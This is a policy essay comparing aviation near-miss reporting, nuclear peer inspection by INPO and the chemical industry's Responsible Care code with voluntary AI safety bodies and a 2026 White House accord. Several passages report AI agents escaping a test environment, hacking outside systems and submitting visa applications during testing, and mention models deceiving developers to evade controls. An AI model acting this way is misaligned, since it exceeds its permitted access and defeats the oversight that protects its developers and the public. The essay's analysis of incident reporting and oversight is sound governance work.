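AI workers can make a public statement or a formal accusation, but they have no option in between like the reporting form that pilots send to NASA. NASA lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American fields that have built similar systems, and it also runs one for the railways. The idea can evidently be adapted to other fields, but AI would need a different version.

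A reporting system would first need to define a near miss. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, its definition mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report its agents' escape from their test environment in July, if nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive the company in that way.

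A better definition might be an event in which a safeguard that people were relying on failed or was bypassed, but no serious harm followed. This would include the July escape, a misuse filter that was off for six hours, and a safety test run on the wrong version of a model. It would exclude the thousands of bad answers that testers deliberately provoke, because in those cases the test is the safeguard, and it worked. A voluntary system could let reporters decide what matters, as ASRS does, because analysts can discard trivial reports. Compulsory reporting needs a tighter definition because companies face penalties for getting it wrong.

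The reports should also go to a neutral recipient. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the safety rules, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to use reports for enforcement. A company that reports a near miss may therefore be giving the state evidence against itself. An industry body could not seek penalties, but competitors would run it. A public institute that tests models without regulating them, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is closer to NASA's position. It would need to be independent enough to send companies unwelcome alerts, which could be difficult if it relied on their goodwill for access to models.

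Reporters would also need different protection. The FAA can offer pilots a waiver because it controls their certificates, but AI engineers have no licence. They have more reason to fear being fired or sued for breach of confidentiality, so the law would have to prohibit both for anyone who reports in good faith. Removing names would not be enough to conceal the source. NASA receives so many reports that one pilot's mistake is hard to trace, whereas perhaps five people at one AI company know about a particular failed test. The recipient might therefore have to delay some notices or combine several cases.

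Incident reports can also contain trade secrets or dangerous details. Publishing an error on a flight chart helps pilots and harms nobody, but publishing the exact wording that makes a model explain how to build a weapon would help attackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires officials to publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries, once a year from January 2027. That protects secrets, but a yearly summary would be too slow for urgent warnings. Flight 514 hit the mountain near Dulles only six weeks after other pilots had narrowly missed it.

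The recipient could instead immediately send a detailed alert to the security teams of companies likely to have the same weakness, and publish the general lesson later. Many lessons can be shared without revealing secrets. For example, a notice could explain that a team had tested an outdated model because its software did not record which version it had loaded. This would not help a rival or an attacker, and every other company could check its own test records the same day.

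## Peer inspection by an industry body in nuclear power

A reporting system reveals only what somebody decides to report, but inspectors can also find problems that staff have missed or stopped noticing. The American nuclear power industry sends its own inspectors to every plant through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. A presidential commission had just told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The commission also wanted a government regulator to set strict standards, so it did not intend INPO to replace the regulator. The member utilities fund INPO, and their chief executives make up most of its board.

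### Two weeks at the plant

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, investigators studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) reports that INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for a single inspection and could not come from the utility being inspected.

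An inspection took five or six weeks:

1. The team spent two weeks studying data that the plant had sent in advance.
2. It spent two weeks at the plant, where it watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training, safety culture and the way staff fixed problems.
3. Back at INPO, the team took a week to write its report, and sometimes another to go through it with INPO's president.
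4. The plant replied with the actions it planned. INPO kept a closer watch on poor performers and arranged help from other plants.

INPO avoids writing its reports as checklists because it doesn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes. Inspections therefore depend heavily on the inspectors' judgement, so it matters that many of them run similar plants themselves. INPO also matches the industry's salaries to attract permanent staff who know as much as the people they inspect. Its budget for 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then running.

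INPO now relies less on periodic visits. Its chief executive, Robert Willard, told a conference that INPO monitors performance all year round (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). Jeff Place, another INPO executive, says that all its stations now report the same data and that just under 70 per cent of them need only the lowest level of attention (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

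### What a bad grade costs

INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. According to the oil spill commission, about 40 per cent of sites received a 1, slightly more received a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent received a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

INPO shares its grades with the utilities but not with the public. Once a year, its president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant received a 4 has to explain it at that meeting. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants that received a 1.

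A chief executive can therefore hardly stay unaware of a problem the way the head of the shuttle programme did before the Challenger accident. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

Grades also affect insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and loss of power production. The insurer charges less for sites with top grades. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's offices but don't get copies. INPO membership is legally voluntary but hard to give up, because a utility that left would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. No utility had tried this when the commission reported.

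INPO can also turn to the NRC, the government regulator. The two meet regularly, and INPO notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant. The NRC's involvement was important in the case that made INPO's reputation. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began to report pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some workers were sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO later condemned the company's restart plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

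Utilities learned from this that INPO had power, but its power was limited. INPO had long pressed the company without success, and the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to.

The oil spill commission considered a strong regulator essential and gave an example of what can happen without one. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns failed to prepare for a fall in house prices.

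### Why utilities agreed to inspect one another

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed study of INPO, Joseph Rees (1994) argued that after Three Mile Island each utility depended on the others' safety, because an accident at the worst plant could ruin them all. The industry united against what he called "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

A common interest in safety isn't enough, however, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that six firms run dangerous plants and that taking proper care costs a firm 10. Each firm that takes care makes an accident less likely, which saves all six firms 3 each. If *c* firms take care, each of them ends up with 3*c* − 10, while each careless firm ends up with 3*c*.

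| Number of careful firms | Result for each careful firm | Result for each careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

Taking care costs a firm 10 and brings it back only 3, whatever the others do, so a firm that takes care alone loses 7. If all six firms take care, each gains 8, but any one of them could get 15 by stopping. A firm that considers only its own finances will therefore stay careless unless the penalty for carelessness is more than 7. If inspectors catch only half of the careless firms, the penalty has to be more than 14.

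An industry body can penalize its members without fining them. INPO uses higher insurance premiums, embarrassment in front of other chief executives, and the possibility of a call to the NRC. The utilities also jointly own their insurer, so they pay for one another's accidents and have a direct reason to be strict.

Rees thought self-interest was only part of the explanation. He called INPO's method "communitarian regulation" and wrote of an "industrial morality". INPO describes plant work in terms of what a responsible person in each job would do, so a poor grade is also a judgement on the managers as professionals. A former nuclear executive compared a grade of 1 to an Academy Award. If managers value their peers' opinion that highly, INPO needs only smaller material penalties than the calculation suggests.

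### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have improved a great deal since INPO began. Claims Journal reports that they ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time by 2010. According to the oil spill commission, automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the country has had no nuclear accident since 1979. Camacho also cites a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

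It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without INPO. Every utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Plants' scores on INPO's safety culture survey are linked to their performance, but we can't tell from that whether INPO's inspections improved either.

Tighter regulation is one rival explanation. A summary published by the American Nuclear Society (ANS) describes how the NRC became more intrusive after Three Mile Island, until its relationship with the industry was "highly adversarial". But *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts that the industry resisted inspections of its management practices, and that in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO's efforts in that area. INPO may therefore deserve more credit for any improvement in management than for better equipment.

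Experience probably helped as well, because utilities had years to learn how to run the same reactors. They also had a financial reason to learn. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, doubted that the industry could correct itself. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) reviewed nine cases of poor safety culture at American plants since the mid-1990s. In all nine, he found, the owners acted only after the NRC intervened, although they already had more information than the NRC did. INPO was also inspecting these plants, so the finding counts against INPO. However, Lochbaum could review only cases that had become public, which leaves out any problems that INPO persuaded utilities to fix quietly.

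NRC officials speak well of INPO. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said at the 2026 conference that INPO had sometimes noticed worsening performance before the NRC did. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". So INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody has shown by how much.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

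In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten away nearly six inches of steel, leaving only a layer about a quarter of an inch thick to hold the water in. According to Lochbaum, if that layer had broken, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island.

The damage had developed over years, and NEI Magazine reports that an NRC team found signs of corrosion dating back to at least 1998. Lochbaum writes that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. Unlike workers at some other troubled plants, staff at Davis-Besse raised problems, but managers did little about them.

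INPO should have caught the corrosion. If it was already visiting every two years, its teams came about twice while acid was eating through the steel. One of its main jobs was also to spread lessons between plants, and an NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had failed to review relevant experience properly.

INPO was much better at judging the problem once it was known. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), INPO sent utilities a confidential report that blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same fault. The public learned of this only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times. Secrecy encourages plants to be frank with INPO, but it stops outsiders from finding out what INPO missed.

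The regulator, the NRC, did no better. It had thought Davis-Besse one of the safest plants in its region and had focused elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had also let the plant postpone a shutdown that was needed to check for cracks. The NRC later fined the owner a record $5.45 million, and the reactor stayed shut for two years.

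A second set of inspectors adds little safety if a plant's good reputation reassures both sets. This concern has returned now that the NRC plans to reduce its inspections. Camacho reports that Nieh has justified the reduction partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. INPO's continuous monitoring may make up for some of the lost inspections, but the NRC's confidence in Davis-Besse also rested on apparently good performance.

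### Ellis's conditions and frontier AI

James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, doubted that other industries could copy it. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), he attributed INPO's success to committed chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, support from the industry, accountability and independence. He also listed four ways nuclear power differs from other industries, and frontier AI companies clearly lack at least two of these advantages.

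| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A shared crisis | Three Mile Island | Alarming incidents, but no comparable disaster |
| Little competition | They mostly served separate regions | They compete for the same customers |
| Near-identical technology | Yes | Similar methods that change quickly |
| Few secrets | Yes | Many valuable secrets |

After Three Mile Island, utilities didn't need to argue about whether an accident could happen. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 frightened many people in the AI industry but didn't create similar agreement about AI's risks. In September, President Trump dismissed warnings about them as "hoaxes", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

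Competition is a greater obstacle. A utility in Ohio loses no customers by helping a plant in Georgia, whereas an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic might learn when Anthropic's next model was coming out. Competition also raises the cost of being careful. If delaying a release for safety lets rivals take customers, a cost of 10 in the calculation above might become 14, and the penalty would have to be more than 11.

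The technology is less of a problem, because frontier companies build their models in similar enough ways that an engineer from one could probably understand another's test records. But a company can release several models in the two years that used to separate INPO's visits, so inspectors would need something closer to continuous monitoring.

Secrecy is already an obstacle to peer inspection in nuclear power itself, where dozens of new companies are developing their own reactor designs. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several were reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Place acknowledges that the newcomers want to protect their intellectual property, and INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it can talk to them.

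This supports Ellis, since newcomers with rival designs are hesitating to join a body that the established utilities value. But they also have other reasons to hesitate. Many are years from producing electricity, and INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors. An adviser to one newcomer, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled its rules for very small reactors. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year.

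Ellis's conditions may also be less fixed than they look. Rees reports that people in the industry remembered each utility before Three Mile Island as an "island unto itself". The utilities became a close community partly by working through INPO. AI companies might likewise learn to trust one another once inspections had begun, especially if inspectors asked only for the information they needed. An inspector checking whether a company had run a safety test on the wrong version of a model, for example, would need to see the test records and the release decision, but not how the model was trained.

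### The Frontier Model Forum

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists its tasks as identifying good safety practices, supporting research, and helping companies share information. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety, and intends to contribute.

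The report describes no inspections, grades or penalties, and no procedure for expelling a member whose safety record gets worse. The Forum could hardly afford inspections. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, about what INPO spent on three reactors in 2010.

The Forum's board has six representatives, one from each member, and four of them have job titles in policy or public affairs. INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives, who can order changes at their own companies. The oil spill commission warned against letting an industry's lobbying organisation run its safety inspections. The Forum isn't a lobbying organisation, but if it started to inspect its members, it would need a board with more authority over engineering and less interest in public relations.

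| Question | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | INPO and its members | The Forum suggests practices; each company decides |
| Who detects departures? | Visiting teams and constant monitoring | Nobody, beyond what members volunteer |
| Who judges them? | Inspectors, then other chief executives | Nobody |
| What follows? | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | No set consequence |

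The Frontier Model Forum does more to share information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security.

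*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update, reports that the Forum's members have exchanged collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, and that this has helped them improve their models' security. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange helped. The Forum also plans to include frontier companies that aren't members.

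The six-firm calculation suggests why sharing came first. If passing on a warning costs a company 2 and saves every company 3, the company gains by doing it even if no other company does, so no penalty is needed. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect outsiders who copy their models and sell cheaper imitations. Postponing a release to repeat a safety test is much more expensive than passing on a warning, and a company has no reason to expect its rivals to do the same unless someone checks.

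A stronger body may be coming. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, to test frontier models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but the companies had not said how it would enforce them (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

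Three companies may be too few. In the calculation, three careful firms lose 1 each while the three careless ones gain 9 each, so the founders would have good reason to recruit their competitors. But some competitors are suspicious. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

The new body would also lack a regulator like the NRC behind it. Stan reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support within the Trump administration. At the end of September, six companies instead signed commitments at the White House. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes these as keeping the United States on a path of self-regulation. Because the commitments are only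 moral, they give no agency the power to shut down an AI model, whereas INPO's inspectors could refer a plant like Peach Bottom to the NRC, which had the power to close it.

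## Voluntary industry codes in chemicals and in AI

Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety and environmental code, began without anything comparable to INPO's inspectors or its ties to a regulator. But it is easier to evaluate than INPO because many chemical companies did not join, so economists can compare plants whose owners adopted the code with similar plants whose owners did not. Their results help in judging the promises AI companies have made since 2024, which also carry no penalties.

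### A code after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the disaster hurt every chemical company's reputation, because most people did not distinguish one company from another. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Because no company could win back trust alone, the industry's main trade association introduced Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and required all its members to adopt it. Its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output.

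The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, products and relations with neighbours. It specified the procedures companies should have but not the results they should achieve. For example, members had to reduce their waste continually, but the code didn't specify by how much. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

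Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never used its power to expel persistent offenders, partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors may impose on one another.

A code like this might still work, because chief executives met regularly, those with poor records risked embarrassment, and companies could copy good methods from one another. But King and Lenox warned that a code without checks can act as a "smoke screen". If careful and careless companies both display membership, outsiders can't tell which ones to pressure. After an accident, a careless member could even cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, in which case the code would do more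 harm than having none.

### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox found that members tended to pollute more than other companies in the same industry and improved more slowly. The code didn't necessarily cause the higher pollution, because companies with bad reputations have more reason to join. The slower improvement is harder to explain this way, though companies that expected to struggle to cut pollution may also have wanted the good publicity more. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

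*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to separate the effect of the Responsible Care code from differences in the kind of company that joins. The study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It needed a reason for joining that was unrelated to a company's later pollution, and one it used was membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Those companies had joined the association for other reasons, and then had to adopt the code or leave.

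After this adjustment, participants' plants released 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so participants were between three and four years behind. The adjustment may be imperfect, since companies that joined a trade association early could differ from the rest in other ways, but the error would have to be large to turn this result into evidence that the code reduced pollution. King and Lenox's smoke screen could explain the higher pollution, but neither study shows that it does.

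### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much more encouraging result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants. But members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with, so the economists estimated how many accidents these plants would have had without the code. Environmental law already required companies whose emissions included a high share of certain hazardous air pollutants to cut those pollutants. The code's pollution rules therefore cost these companies little extra, and they were more likely to join. If that share has no effect of its own on accidents, the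 economists can use it to isolate the effect of the code.

| Type of accident | Estimated yearly chance at a member's plant without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31% | 1.32% |
| Linked to process safety or to the code's rules | 6.70% | 0.95% |
| Fatal | 1.10% | 0.50% |

By these estimates, the code prevented 69 per cent of accidents at members' plants. That would be remarkable for a code without penalties, and there are reasons to doubt it.

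The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser test than the usual 5 per cent, and the reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant at either level. The first two rows are also inconsistent, because the second covers only some of the accidents in the first but has a higher estimated rate without the code. When the economists instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction shrank from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year to 0.66. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its early years, but perhaps far fewer than 69 per cent.

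### Compulsory certificates

Critics of the code wanted outside checks. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only about one in ten answered all nine. The trade association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

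From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Li and colleagues tested whether this reduced accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. They compared the change in members' accident rates after 2005 with the change at similar non-members, to exclude the effect of anything that made the whole industry safer. They found no significant effect on accidents overall, on fatal accidents, or on those linked to process safety or the code's rules. Accidents this serious are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

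Li and colleagues also ran an analysis like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's for the later period they studied, and found that membership no longer made a significant difference. The early benefit may have worn off, or other companies may have caught up.

Certification seems to have done more to reduce pollution. Li and colleagues cite Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), who found that members reduced their pollution more than non-members did once certification became compulsory. If that is right, outside checks made the most difference in the area where the code had performed worst without them.

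### Who pays for the damage

An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers, and leads to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the property damage alone at $26 million per accident. They argue that managers can prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by paying more attention, and that workers will cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Requiring a chief executive to sign a safety report every year may therefore help, because the code is a reminder to do what is already in the company's interest.

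Pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Several of the chemicals in these studies were unregulated, so a company could release them without a fine, and reducing them often meant buying new equipment. In terms of the six-firm calculation, preventing explosions nearly pays for itself, but preventing emissions costs the company more than it saves unless someone penalises it for polluting.

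The law also treated the two problems differently. Government inspectors could already fine plants for unsafe working conditions, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation. Their explanation fits the evidence well, but nobody has tested it directly. The evidence on accidents is also weaker than the evidence on the other problem.

### From Seoul to the White House

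At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The commitments set no penalty for breaking these promises. Most of the leading signatories published a framework, which is easy to do, but pausing work on a model is expensive, and four signatories have since weakened or dropped their pledges to do so.

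The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is currently the most important voluntary code for AI companies in the United States. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Chief executives signed for most of the companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing.

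Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
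- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

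The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene the board committee. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

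### The case for the accord

The accord starts with several things Responsible Care lacked. The chemical industry took more than fifteen years to require outside certificates, while the AI companies are due to hire their auditors about three months after signing. The deadlines are also public and specific, so in January reporters can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to explain why.

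The board committee could be valuable too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the people who run the controls report to directors as well as to executives. That would make it harder for a warning to get no further than one manager, as happened with the engineers' objections on the night before Challenger's launch.

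It also helps that there are only six signatories. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups need penalties to stop members from leaving the work to others, while in a small group one or two members may care enough about the result to do most of it themselves. DuPont was so large that it stood to gain from a better reputation for the whole chemical industry, even if smaller companies did nothing. Google or OpenAI might reason the same way about AI. With so few companies, everyone will also notice if one drops out.

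Supporters of the accord also prefer it to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed the accord, but called it only "a start".

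### Controls that work "as intended"

The accord has the same basic weakness as the chemical industry's code, in that each company decides how much safety to aim for. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose the engineer who found that a safety test had been run on the wrong version of a model works for a signatory. If the company's rules require tests on the version that customers will get, an auditor who reads the test records can report the mistake to the board. If the rules only require a test at some point before release, the control has worked as intended and the auditor has nothing to report.

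| Question | Responsible Care before 2005 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The trade association lists practices; each company sets its own targets | The accord lists four layers; each company designs its own controls |
| Who detects departures? | The company, with peer reviews from 1996 | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Who judges them? | The company's managers, under some pressure from other chief executives | A committee of the company's own board |
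| What follows? | Embarrassment; expulsion in theory | No set consequence |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep the most serious risks out of the audit's scope. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would presumably benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but she is right that the accord leaves this gap.

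Under the published commitments, the auditors also report their findings to the board, and the companies have no duty to tell the public. This risks the smoke screen that King and Lenox described, because if all six companies announce in January that they have an auditor, they will look equally careful whatever the auditors later find.

Without a formal penalty, the government can only apply informal pressure. The task force took its first action in October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A White House warning can worry companies, but they can't predict what the administration will do if they ignore it, and a president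 who wants AI firms to police themselves may not do much.

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, wants binding rules. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes making it "mandatory under the rule of law" for governments to test the most advanced models before release. Companies would still run their own tests and hire outside assessors, but the government would set the requirements.

California law may already give the accord a little force. SB 53 makes large developers' safety frameworks binding, so a company that wrote its accord controls into its framework would make its moral commitment legally binding, at least in that state. The accord doesn't ask companies to do this, and a cautious lawyer might well advise against it.

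### Explosions and emissions in AI

The chemical studies suggest that the accord will work better for some dangers than for others. An AI agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company is something like an explosion at a chemical plant, because the victim may trace the attack and sue, and customers may lose confidence in the developer. Every signatory has its own reasons to prevent this, so an extra team and a worried board committee could make a difference.

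A model that helps a stranger make a weapon is more like a source of pollution, because the harm falls on other people, investigators may never learn which model helped, and strict filters cost money and annoy legitimate customers. The comparison isn't exact, since a company whose records tied it to a deadly attack could face ruinous lawsuits. But misuse is the risk where a company has the most to gain from weak controls that look good on paper, and where a strict outside audit would add the most.

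Nobody will be able to test this prediction the way economists tested Responsible Care. American law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases and serious accidents, whether or not their owners had signed the code. Without those reports, economists could not have discovered that members polluted more. AI companies have no comparable duty to publish how often their safeguards fail. The accord also covers most of the leading American developers, which leaves few similar companies outside it for comparison. Researchers could at least compare each signatory's record before and after its first audit, but the companies would have to start publishing their failures now.

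## Professional codes of ethics and their effect on decisions

Responsible Care and the White House accord apply to companies, while the ACM, the IEEE and BCS write codes of ethics for individual engineers. Under all three codes, members have duties to the public as well as to their employer. It is much less clear whether the codes change what engineers decide.

### What the codes require

ACM members must treat the public good as "the paramount consideration" in their decisions, according to Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles*. Another principle, listed in Edinburgh Napier University's *Professional Codes of Ethics*, requires special care with systems that become part of society's infrastructure, which could well include a popular AI model.

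IEEE members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. In its position statement on AI, IEEE (2023) quotes both duties and a third, to improve people's understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems".

The BCS code (2022) is weaker on this point, since members need only "have due regard" for public health, privacy, security and wellbeing. But it gives more guidance on disagreements at work. A member whose professional judgement conflicts with an instruction must explain to the employer the likely risks and consequences. Members may not disclose confidential information unless the employer agrees or the law requires it, but they must support colleagues who blow the whistle in good faith.

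Under any of these codes, the engineer who found that her team had tested the wrong version of a model should tell her manager. The codes differ on what she should do if the manager releases the model anyway. The IEEE code requires her to disclose dangers but doesn't specify to whom, so she could read it as a duty to warn a regulator. Under the BCS code, she may have done enough by explaining the risks. She might even break that code by giving a regulator confidential test results without permission, because it makes an exception for disclosures the law requires, and whistleblower laws usually permit such reports without requiring them.

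### What happens to a complaint

The heaviest sanction at the ACM, the IEEE and the BCS is expulsion. They differ more in which complaints they will hear, according to the ACM's 2022 enforcement procedures, the IEEE's guide to its reporting line and the BCS code.

| | ACM | IEEE | BCS |
|---|---|---|---|
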